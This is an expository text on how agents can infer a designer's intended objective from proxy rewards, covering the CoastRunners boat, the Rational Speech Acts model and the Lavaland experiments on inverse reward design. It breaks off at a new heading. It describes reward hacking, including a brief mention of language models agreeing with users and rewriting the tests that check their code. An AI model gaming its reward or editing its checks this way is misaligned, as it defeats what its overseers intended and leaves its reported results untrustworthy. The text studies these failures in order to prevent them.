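# Inferring what a designer or partner intends from reward functions, actions and examples

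## Stated objectives, intended objectives and how meaning is inferred

People who build artificial agents usually tell them what to do through a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the agent tries to get the highest total score it can. The agent can treat this rule as a complete statement of its task, or as evidence from which to infer what its author wanted. Research on this kind of inference draws on robotics, machine learning and the study of language. It also covers demonstrations, examples and physical arrangements, since people use these to convey goals too.

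OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) shows what can happen when an agent takes a reward at face value. The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error against a score. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

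The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later described the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. On this account, the points for hitting green blocks changed which behaviour was best. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. Either way, someone had chosen a measure that usually goes along with racing well, and the agent pursued that measure. One remedy OpenAI proposed was to train an agent on many similar games so that it would learn that racing games are normally about finishing, which is closer to how a person understands the task. OpenAI added that such common sense could also mislead an agent. If it had learned from games that driving off the road has minor consequences, it might apply that lesson where the consequences are serious.

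The problem seen in video games also occurs in current language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases where these models learn to pad their answers, agree with the user or rewrite the tests meant to check their code.

### True reward and proxy reward

The standard mathematical setting for these agents is the Markov decision process. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and a horizon, the number of steps the agent plans for. A policy gives the probability of each action for every state and time step. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. In CoastRunners, the state would include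 the positions of the boat and the targets, and circling in the lagoon earns more reward than any policy of the kind the researchers had pictured.

The formalism does not specify where the reward function comes from. A designer has to write it, so there are two reward functions to distinguish. The true reward is the objective the designer has in mind, which the agent cannot observe. The proxy reward is the function she writes down or trains the agent on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat both as weighted sums of features, which are measurable aspects of what happened. For a boat race, the features might be finishing place, time taken and targets hit. The CoastRunners score puts its weight on the targets and none directly on the finish, whereas the researchers intended roughly the opposite weighting.

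A misspecified objective is a proxy reward whose highest-scoring behaviour is not the one the designer wanted. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to rank behaviours as the true reward would. A proxy can fail this test just by putting two bad outcomes in the wrong order, so few rewards seem likely to meet it. The top-ranked behaviour matters most for an agent that is very good at finding it, but the rest of the ranking matters for an agent that never does.

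Misspecification causes harm in two main ways, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of each. The first is a negative side effect, which is harm that occurs because the proxy reward omits something that matters. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not exempt his food or his family. The second is reward hacking, which is scoring highly on the proxy reward in a way that defeats the true reward. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dust it collects can eject the dust and collect it again. The boat arguably did both, since its circling defeated the purpose of the race and the score did not penalize collisions.

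Reward hacking is hard to define exactly. Wang and colleagues cite a definition by Skalse and others, which says that it occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true reward. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarks that people tend to know it when they see it, and proposes a definition based on a range of reference behaviour. Under this definition, the proxy goes together with the true objective within that range, but pursuing it outside the range makes the system worse at the true objective. The boat fits this definition well, because points and finishing presumably go together among people who play the game as a race, and what the boat does in the lagoon is outside anything those players do.

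### From a choice to the reason for it

To get from what a person did back to what she wanted, an observer can use Bayes' rule:

P(intention | signal) ∝ P(signal | intention) × P(intention)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the intention seemed before the observer saw the signal. The middle term is how likely a person with that intention would be to produce that signal. The observer multiplies the two for every intention on the list and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The rule itself is a theorem of probability, so the only part open to dispute is the middle term, which amounts to a theory of how people act.

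Researchers usually assume that a person is noisily rational, meaning that she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(beta × value), so better options are likelier but not certain. Beta measures how reliably she picks the better option. Researchers avoid the simpler assumption that people always pick the best option because a single mistake would then lead an observer to assign the person's real intention a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

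Suppose Ana can walk from her gate to her front door by cutting across the lawn or following a gravel path round it. If she cares only about time, the lawn is worth 3 to her and the path 2. With beta at 1, she takes the lawn with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)), or about 0.73. With beta at 5, the probability rises to 0.993, and with beta at 0 it is 0.5. Only the difference between the values matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Doubling both values has the same effect as doubling beta, so an observer cannot tell from a single choice whether Ana cares a lot or is merely consistent.

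Suppose an observer sees Ana take the gravel path but doesn't know whether she wants to save time or spare the grass, and initially thinks the two motives equally likely. If she wants to spare the grass, the values are reversed, with 2 for the lawn and 3 for the path. With beta at 1, she would take the path with probability 0.73 if she wanted to spare the grass and 0.27 if she wanted to save time, so the observer's belief that she wants to spare the grass rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she takes the path again the next day, it rises to 0.88. An observer who assumed a beta of 2 would reach 0.88 after a single trip, so overestimating someone's reliability is much like counting the same evidence twice.

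When this inference is applied to long sequences of actions, it is called inverse reinforcement learning. The observer infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the method to work by Ng and Russell in 2000 and by Ziebart and others in 2008. Ziebart's version applies the noisily rational rule to whole trajectories, so a route becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward increases. Ana's case also hints at the method's persistent difficulty. She might have gone round by the path to look at the roses, and any motive that makes the path better by the same margin explains her walk equally well.

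### What "some" suggests

The study of language has a more developed theory of how people choose signals. If someone says "some of the apples are red", a listener will usually conclude that not all of them are, even though the sentence would still be true if every apple were red. The listener infers this from what the speaker could have said instead, because if she had meant all of them, she would have said "all".

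Paul Grice gave the general account of such conclusions, which he named implicatures. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from a cooperative principle, which says that people expect each other's remarks to serve the accepted purpose of the conversation. He places four kinds of maxim under this principle, which are Quantity (be as informative as the purpose requires), Quality (try to say what is true), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear and brief). When a speaker seems to break the principle, a listener works out the implicature by assuming she is still following it and asking what she must therefore think. Grice's best-known example is a letter of reference for a philosophy post that praises the candidate's English and his attendance at tutorials and says nothing else. The writer knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader can infer that he thinks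 the candidate is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it down.

The basic idea is older. In an 1867 passage reproduced in the chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, John Stuart Mill observed that a person who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, because she would probably have said so if she had. Mill added that the inference presumes she knew whether the children she saw were all of them.

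*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) sets out the classic reasoning by which a listener infers "not all" from "some". The speaker used "some" where "all" would have been relevant and more informative. She would have used "all" if she had known it to be true, and she is well informed on the matter, so "all" is false. On this view, the implicature either arises or does not. Experiments show, however, that listeners vary in how strongly they draw it, and a speaker can cancel it in mid-sentence ("some of the students passed; indeed, all of them did"). A theory that uses degrees of belief can explain both facts more easily.

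### The Rational Speech Acts model

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman published in its basic form in 2012, expresses Grice's reasoning with Bayes' rule. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents it as three layers, each of which models reasoning about the one below. Here, w is a state of the world and u is an utterance.

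Literal listener: L0(w | u) ∝ true(u, w) × P(w)

Informative speaker: S1(u | w) ∝ exp(alpha × [log L0(w | u) − cost(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) × P(w)

The literal listener rules out the worlds in which the utterance is false (true(u, w) is 1 or 0) and keeps the prior over the rest. The speaker knows the real world and values an utterance by how confident of that world it would leave the literal listener, minus the effort of saying it. She chooses by the noisily rational rule again, with alpha in place of beta. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the world from the speaker's choice of utterance. Scontras and colleagues point out that the speaker's rule expresses three of Grice's maxims numerically: she avoids false sentences, favours informative ones and saves effort.

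Take two equally likely worlds, "some but not all" and "all", two utterances, "some" and "all", no costs and alpha at 1.

- **Literal listener.** "Some" is true in both worlds, so hearing it leaves him at 0.5 for each. "All" is true in only one, so hearing it makes him certain.
- **Informative speaker.** In the "some but not all" world, only "some" is true and she says it with probability 1. In the "all" world, "some" would give the literal listener 0.5 belief in the truth and "all" would give him 1. She chooses in that proportion, which is one third "some" and two thirds "all".
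- **Pragmatic listener.** On hearing "some" he weighs 1 × 0.5 for "some but not all" against 1/3 × 0.5 for "all". The ratio is three to one, so his belief in "some but not all" moves from 0.5 to 0.75.

The listener's inference is stronger when the speaker is more reliable, reaching 0.83 when alpha is 2 and 0.94 when alpha is 4.

The answer also depends on the choice set, the options the interpreter believes the person was choosing among. Suppose the speaker can also say "some but not all", with no penalty for the longer phrase. In the "some but not all" world she now says plain "some" only a third of the time, as often as in the "all" world, so a pragmatic listener who hears "some" again gives each world a probability of 0.5. The implicature disappears because the speaker had a better way to express it. Degen's remedy is the cost term, which penalizes a longer phrase because it takes more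 effort. If the penalty halves the weight of the long phrase, the listener's probability for the "some but not all" world rises to 0.6.

A listener's prior beliefs also affect what they infer. Degen imagines a plate of cookies and a man named Alex who nearly always finishes the plate. In the two-world version, if "all" has a prior of 0.9 and the literal listener weights both worlds equally, hearing that Alex ate "some" lowers belief in "all" to 0.75, so it is still most likely that he ate everything. (If the literal listener shares the prior, which modellers handle differently, the figure is 0.81.) Degen reports preliminary findings that prior beliefs influence people's inferences of this kind less than the model predicts, though they matter a good deal when listeners work out which object a speaker is referring to.

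The model's clearest tests have involved reference to objects. Scontras and colleagues use a scene with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may say one word. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviews experiments with similar scenes. In the original experiment, participants divided 100 dollars in bets among the possible answers, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with their average bets on what a speaker would say and how a listener would interpret it. Later studies replicated the result. Few people seem to reason beyond the model's three layers. Most performed at chance on problems that required it, and in one more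 complex task about 15 percent showed some sign of doing so.

Goodman and Frank also discuss how children interpret language. In one study, most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. Yet three-year-olds show signs of drawing similar inferences when the alternatives are simple objects in plain view. One explanation is that young children can reason about alternatives but fail with "some" because they don't think of "all" as something the speaker might have said.

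*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) contains an objection to reading the model as a version of Grice: a literal listener has no useful place in his scheme, and the model's speaker is really a naive one, who talks as if her hearer attended only to literal meaning. Degen concedes part of this, since most modellers treat the literal listener as a dummy that stops the regress of "she thinks that he thinks" and don't claim that such people exist. The objection has some force against the model as an account of human psychology, but much less when the audience is a machine. A designer who writes a reward function for an ordinary reinforcement learner really is addressing a literal listener, one that will maximise whatever she writes, and a competent designer writes the function with that in mind.

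### Signals other than sentences

Grice thought his principles also applied outside conversation. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, he wrote, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six, and if I need sugar for a cake, I do not expect salt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly draw the parallel with reward functions, with the designer as the speaker. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) treats examples of what a program should do as utterances and the programs themselves as worlds, and keeps the same three layers.

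To infer what a person intends from a reward function, an arm movement, an example or the placement of an object, the interpreter needs a list of intentions the person might have, the choice set of signals she could have sent, and a model of how an intention leads to a signal. An error in any of these spoils the inference. The "some but not all" calculation shows the effect of a wrong choice set. A wrong list of intentions is probably worse, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the intentions on the list. If the true one is missing, the least bad of the wrong answers can look nearly certain.

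The model of how intentions lead to signals has to specify whether the person was trying to inform anyone. Ana's route around her lawn revealed how she felt about the grass, but she did not choose it to tell the neighbours. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* illustrates the difference with someone who says "I am sleepy" through a yawn. The listener would have concluded from the yawn that the speaker was sleepy, whatever the words were. A person communicates, in Grice's sense, when they intend to have an effect on an audience and intend that effect to come about through the audience recognising their intention.

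An actor is literal if he pursues his goal without regard to what others will infer, and pedagogic if he chooses actions partly for what they will teach an observer, as in a demonstration for a pupil. A literal interpreter assumes a literal actor, while a pragmatic interpreter assumes that the actor chose the signal to inform. The formulas for the two kinds of behaviour differ in the exponent, which is the action's value to the actor when the behaviour merely reveals his goal, and how well the observer will understand the message when the behaviour is meant to inform.

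The apples example gives a rough measure of how much the intention to inform adds to what a listener can infer. Suppose a speaker picks at random among true sentences. She says "some" half the time in the "all" world and always in the other world, so when a listener who knows this hears "some", his probability for the other world rises from 0.5 to 0.67. It rises further to 0.75, or to 0.94 with a very reliable speaker, if he assumes that she wants him to understand. A listener who is wrong about this will either read a message into words chosen only for convenience or miss part of what the speaker meant to convey.

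Mill's condition also applies to machines, and for reward functions it may be the hardest to meet. A speaker's choice not to say "all" is informative because she had looked at the apples. A reward function has no term for anything its designer never thought of, so a missing term can mean either that she did not care about something or that she did not think of it. An agent that reads every omission as indifference will misread the second kind. To tell them apart, it needs some knowledge of the training environment, the setting the designer had in mind when she wrote the proxy reward. Inverse reward design, the method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 for inferring the true reward from the proxy, depends on this information.

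## Inverse reward design: a robot that treats its reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their method through the example of Alice, an engineer building a robot to reach a target. She expects only grass and dirt, and she wants the robot to arrive quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She trains a perception system to tell the terrains apart, writes a reward function that relies on its labels, and checks that the robot drives sensibly. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which the perception system has never seen. The system gives the lava a meaningless label, the reward function converts that label into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into it.

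Alice's reward function contains no information about lava, but the robot could still know that there was no lava where she tested it. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same driving there, so her choice is not evidence that she is happy for the robot to cross lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalise this by assuming that the better a proxy reward makes the robot behave in the training environment, judged by the true reward, the more likely a designer is to write it. The robot can then infer from the proxy what the true reward might be, and act cautiously wherever the possible true rewards differ.

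### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had earlier studied the designer's side of this problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which asked what reward function evolution ought to give a learning animal. Their framework has a learning agent, a space of possible reward functions, a range of environments the agent might be born into, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

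They tested this in a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers searched 3,240 reward functions, and many produced fitter agents than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one also penalised thirst slightly. Some others rewarded the agent so much for not being thirsty that it rarely ate.

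A good proxy reward can therefore differ from the true reward on purpose, because a limited learner may need hints. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the framework but assume that the limited party is the designer, who makes mistakes. In their version, a reward design problem consists of

- the true reward,
- a model of the world the designer has in mind (the training environment),
- the set of proxy rewards she could write, and
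- an agent model, which predicts what the robot would do in that world under each proxy.

Alice has to find the proxy whose predicted behaviour scores best on the true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot is given the training environment, the available proxies, the agent model and the proxy she picked, and has to infer a probability distribution over true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of possible proxies. For example, Alice may care about lava even if her perception system gives her no way to include it in a proxy.

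### From the proxy to a distribution over true rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start the inference by assuming that the designer expects a noisily rational robot, one that follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(proxy reward of that trajectory). Given a proxy and a map of the training environment, the robot can calculate the average feature counts its behaviour would produce there, such as the number of steps taken and the number of grass cells crossed. It can then score that behaviour under any candidate true reward by multiplying each count by its weight in that reward and adding the results. The total, written V(true, proxy), is the value under that candidate of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training.

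The designer is noisily rational too, and V is what she is trying to make large:

P(proxy | true) ∝ exp(beta × V(true, proxy))

Beta measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(true | proxy) ∝ P(true) × exp(beta × V(true, proxy)) / Z(true)

Z(true), the normaliser, is the sum of exp(beta × V) over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by it makes her choice probabilities add up to 1 for each candidate true reward.

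For example, suppose the training ground offers two routes to the target. One takes 3 steps and crosses 2 grass cells, and the other takes 5 steps and crosses none. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the reward for arriving is the same on both routes, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Alice can write one of two proxies, and each produces a different route. The robot's prior gives equal probability to all six combinations of a true weight of -2 or 0 on a grass cell and -10, 0 or +10 on a lava cell. Beta is 1.

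| True grass weight | 3-step route over grass | 5-step route on dirt | Chance that Alice writes the 5-step proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | -7 | -5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | -3 | -5 | 0.12 |

If Alice minds about grass, the short route is worth -3 - 4 = -7, and she writes the proxy for the longer route with probability exp(-5) / (exp(-5) + exp(-7)), or about 0.88. If she does not mind, the probability is 0.12. Because she wrote that proxy, the robot raises its probability that the grass weight is -2 from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or about 0.88.

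All of that change in probability comes from the normaliser, Z. The 5-step route is worth -5 whether or not Alice minds about grass, so a robot that left out Z would stay at 0.5. The evidence is that she turned down a route that would have been better if she did not care about grass and worse if she did.

Neither route crosses any lava, so the lava weight does not change any number in the table, and each of its three values keeps a probability of one third. The robot has learned from a single proxy that grass probably matters and that it has no information about lava.

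This result depends on the robot having an accurate model of the training environment. Suppose Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of zero, and the robot wrongly believes that the training environment also had a 3-step shortcut over one lava cell and a 5-step route around it on dirt. The proxy would have sent the robot over the lava, so the robot would assume that Alice had considered that behaviour and accepted it. If the other proxy she could have chosen would have sent it around, the same formula cuts the robot's belief in the -10 weight from one third to about 0.0002.

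### Computing the normaliser

The normaliser Z has only two terms in this example. In a realistic problem, a proxy can be any vector of weights, so the sum becomes an integral over all of them. The robot has to solve a planning problem for each proxy to find out what behaviour it would produce. It also needs a separate value of Z for every true reward it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to approximate Z.

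One is to sample a few proxies at random, plan with each of them in the training environment and add up the results. They found it helped to include in the sum the behaviour that is best under the candidate true reward. Otherwise, the random sample may contain nothing that does well under that candidate, and Alice's proxy would look like a very good choice for it only because the sampled alternatives were poor.

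The other approximation replaces the set of proxies with the set of trajectories, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the average feature counts, and then acts as if Alice had given it beta demonstrations with those counts. Beta is higher when the robot assumes she is more skilled. If beta is 3, the robot behaves as though she had driven the course three times.

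In the grass example the two approaches agree because each route has exactly one proxy. They give different answers when many proxies lead to the same behaviour. If ten proxies send the robot over the grass and one sends it round, the full formula raises belief in the -2 grass weight to 0.97, since a careless designer would probably have ended up with one of the ten. The demonstration method still gives 0.88, because it counts routes and there are still only two. It is hard to know which figure to trust more, because nobody has a list of the reward functions that a real designer passed over.

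### Acting on an uncertain reward

Once the robot has its beliefs, it has to choose a route. Suppose the direct route to the target now takes 3 steps, one of them over lava, and the detour takes 5 steps, all on dirt.

| | 3-step route over lava | 5-step route on dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Lava weight -10 | -13 | -5 |
| Lava weight 0 | -3 | -5 |
| Lava weight +10 | +7 | -5 |
| Average | -3 | -5 |
| Worst case | -13 | -5 |

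A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible reward functions crosses the lava to save two steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this would happen in general, because maximising expected reward over a set of possible reward functions is the same as planning with their average. The robot is uncertain about lava, but the possible weights average to zero, the same weight it would use if it read Alice's proxy literally.

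They use risk-averse planning instead, choosing a plan that does acceptably under every plausible reward. In their version, the robot samples possible true rewards from its beliefs and picks the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest. Here that plan is to go round, which scores -5. The robot would also go round a cell that was really worth +10, scoring 12 points less than if it had crossed, because its beliefs don't distinguish that cell from lava.

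*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a less drastic rule, conditional value at risk, which is the average score over some worst-scoring fraction of the possibilities. With the fraction set at one fifth, a robot that knows nothing about the cell scores the direct route at -13 and goes round, just as the worst-case planner does. If the robot were instead 95 percent sure that the cell was worth +10, with a 5 percent chance of -10, the direct route would average +2 over the worst fifth. The robot would then cross, whereas the worst-case planner would still refuse. A softer rule helps a robot that already has some evidence about unfamiliar terrain, but the robot has to get that evidence some other way.

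Worst-case planning has a more technical difficulty, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Rewards are relative, and the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't affect a planner that uses averages. It doesn't affect the inference either, as they prove for both the full formula and the demonstration method. But it can reverse the decision of a worst-case planner. If we measure the routes in the example against the lava route, the lava route scores 0 under all three lava weights, while the way round scores +8, -2 or -12. The worst case is now -12 for going round and 0 for crossing, so the robot crosses, even though no facts or beliefs have changed.

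The robot therefore needs a sensible reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three.

- **The starting state.** If its features count as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The behaviour seen in training.** The robot scores each plan against the feature counts that the proxy would have produced in the training environment, and falls back on matching them when in doubt.
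- **The other trajectories available.** The robot corrects each possible reward for how much reward there is to be had under it, so that it looks for plans that compare well with the alternatives.

Using the training behaviour as the reference worked best in the researchers' trials. It gives the right answer in the lava example because the familiar 5-step drive on dirt scores zero and the lava route scores -8 at worst. They suspect it did well because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for a similar route to exist, and they expect the best choice of reference to vary with the situation.

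The robot can take the worst case once for a whole route or separately at every step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, because it can assume a different true reward for each cell, but it was much more reliable. This is probably because the robot works from a limited sample of rewards. If it meets several unfamiliar terrains, the sample may contain one reward that makes the first terrain terrible and another that makes the second terrible, but none that does both. A stepwise planner can apply each of those rewards to the relevant terrain.

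### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on simulated grid maps they called Lavaland, where the robot moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. In every condition, they compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used each of the two approximations and planned for the worst case. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

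In two of the four conditions, the robot's features identified the terrain. In the negative side effect condition, the robot had a lava indicator, but there was no lava in training, so any weight on the indicator would have produced the same behaviour there. In the reward hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every cell during training. On the test maps, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. A robot that took its reward function literally and relied on the second sensor would head for the lava, much as the CoastRunners boat headed for its three targets. A robot using inverse reward design can tell that Alice might equally well have put her weights on the other sensor, so if it plans for the worst case, it prefers a target that both sensors identify.

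The other two conditions were more realistic because the robot had no terrain labels. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depended on the terrain. The designer intended values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and -0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one condition, she sampled 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to the intended values. In the other, she trained a classifier to sort cells into the three terrains and assigned the intended values to its output.

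In the side effect and reward hacking conditions, the robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot. The result was essentially the same in the raw observation condition, which is more impressive because no single number in the robot's input represented lava. This worked because behaviour in training depends mainly on how three terrains compare, which determines only a few of the 50 weights or combinations of them. The reward for lava's readings depends on the undetermined ones, so some of the plausible true rewards score lava very badly, and a worst-case planner avoids it.

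All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It has only three labels and must give one of them to every lava cell, and the literal robot is attracted to any cell labelled as the target. Even if each lava cell had only a one in ten chance of getting that label, a map with ten lava cells would have a 65 percent chance of containing at least one false target. The robots using inverse reward design did worse because they were looking for a linear reward on the raw observations, while the behaviour they had to explain came from a reward on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those observations. They had to find a linear reward that roughly reproduced the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. With raw observations, the proxy was already a linear reward, so the first task was nearly done.

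The experiment counts runs that touch lava, which does not measure how much caution hurt the robot's performance on its task. A robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planner through a preliminary comparison that used the features of the side effect and reward hacking conditions, which probably made the results in those conditions look slightly better. No human designer took part. In the two conditions with terrain indicators, the experimenters picked the proxy at random, so those runs test whether the robot avoids what it has not seen before, not whether it can recover what somebody wanted.

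### The designer as a speaker

Inverse reward design closely parallels the Rational Speech Acts model. The possible true rewards correspond to states of the world, the proxies to utterances, Alice to the speaker, and the robot to the pragmatic listener.

Models of this kind usually assume that the speaker wants to inform the listener, as *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) notes. Alice, however, only wants the robot to drive well on her test ground. She would be satisfied even if it learned nothing from her proxy, as long as it drove well there.

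This changes how the robot should interpret an omission. Suppose the robot treated Alice as an informative speaker who could write a penalty for lava, write a bonus for it or leave it out, with a zero weight counting as leaving it out. After an omission, a literal listener would give probability one third to each possible lava weight (-10, 0 and +10), while an explicit weight would make him certain. With alpha at 1, a speaker who knew that lava was worth -10 would leave it out only a quarter of the time, and so would a speaker who knew it was worth +10. If lava did not matter, she would always leave it out. The omission would therefore raise the robot's belief that lava is harmless from one third to two thirds. This is the inference people make from "some" to "not all", and here it is a mistake. Under inverse reward design, the belief stays at one third, because the test ground had no lava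 and mentioning it would not have improved anything there.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place the method in a wider family by treating many kinds of human feedback as noisily rational choices from a set of options, with a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. For a proxy reward, the options are the proxies the designer might have written, and the rule maps each proxy to the behaviour it produces in training. For a demonstration, the options are all the routes the person could have shown, and no translation is needed. The paper describes the language version as equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model. The structure does seem equivalent, but in its formula a speaker values an instruction by the reward of the behaviour that fits it, which is Alice's aim rather than an informative speaker's.

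Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, make the difference explicit and study when it matters. Their speaker knows which features make a mushroom tasty or toxic, and she wants a listener to pick good ones. She can name a mushroom to pick or state the value of a feature, such as its colour. The researchers vary her horizon, the number of mushroom patches she has in mind. With a horizon of one, she has the same objective as a designer who considers only the training environment, and she often just names a mushroom. With a horizon above two, she always describes features when she can, because descriptions also apply to patches nobody has seen yet. So a speaker who cares about enough unknown situations informs her listener, but only as a means to good behaviour.

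When the listener knows the speaker's horizon, the inference is the same as inverse reward design. In their simulations, it helped most when the speaker had a short horizon and was not trying to say anything general, which is Alice's position. But a listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had drew conclusions that were too broad, and did worse than one who took her words literally. A listener who inferred the horizon along with the reward avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions. This work did not include human speakers either.

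### How real designers err

The central assumption is that a proxy reward produces roughly the right behaviour in the setting its designer had in mind. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 participants with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward function for a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agent. The reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water were.

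The best behaviour under 25 of the 30 rewards was correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but this fell to 14 when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 people had therefore written a reward that was right in an easy layout and wrong in a harder one, which Booth and colleagues take as support for inverse reward design. The participants also tended to work in a way that fits the model, trying about four different rewards each and watching what the agent did.

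But five of the rewards failed even in the easy layout, for a common reason. Most participants scored each condition by how good it was in itself and overlooked that an agent adds up its reward over time. One of them gave -1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking looks reasonable. A robot using inverse reward design would work out this behaviour and treat it as evidence that the designer wanted it.

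Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats a designer's errors as independent and random, and say it needs to allow for systematic bias. Lowering beta would not be enough, because it makes the robot less confident in what it infers from the proxy, but the evidence still points towards drinking for ever.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward often suits one learning algorithm and not another. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. If Alice tuned her reward by watching how a particular learner performed with it, the robot's agent model needs to reflect that learner's behavior. A model that assumes a nearly optimal planner may misrepresent what she saw and accepted.

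### Rewards the robot does not consider

Worst-case planning does not protect a robot whose list of possible rewards leaves out the true one, because the robot considers only the rewards on its list. If the robot in the example had considered lava weights of 0 and +10 but not -10, the worst score for the lava route would be -3, and even the most cautious planner would cross the lava.

Restricting the list to weighted sums of features can exclude the true reward without anybody noticing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that perceives terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. Any weighted sum of the colours then gives the target the combined score of lava and grass. If lava is worth -10 and grass -2, the target is worth -12, so no reward on the list can make lava and grass bad and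 the target good. Jeon and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

A richer set of possible rewards would help with colours but require more computation. The robot already has to solve planning problems as part of its inference, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as the bottleneck that limits the method to small worlds. Later work has mostly looked for ways to handle a doubtful proxy with less computation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy using people's preferences between behaviours, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies at once.

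A longer list of possible rewards also tends to make a worst-case planner avoid more unfamiliar cells, since each added reward may rate one of them very low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The robot can't tell the two apart by reasoning further about Alice's proxy, because she wrote it for terrain that had neither. The researchers expected that the robot would have to ask her.

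## Combining several reward functions, questions and corrections

After studying one proxy reward, a robot still has many possible true rewards to choose from. To narrow them down, it needs more evidence from the designer, which takes her time to provide. Designers already spend a lot of time on rewards, mostly on trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had published work on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably. A robot could have learned from the earlier versions as well as the last one, which the teams kept.

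### One reward for each environment

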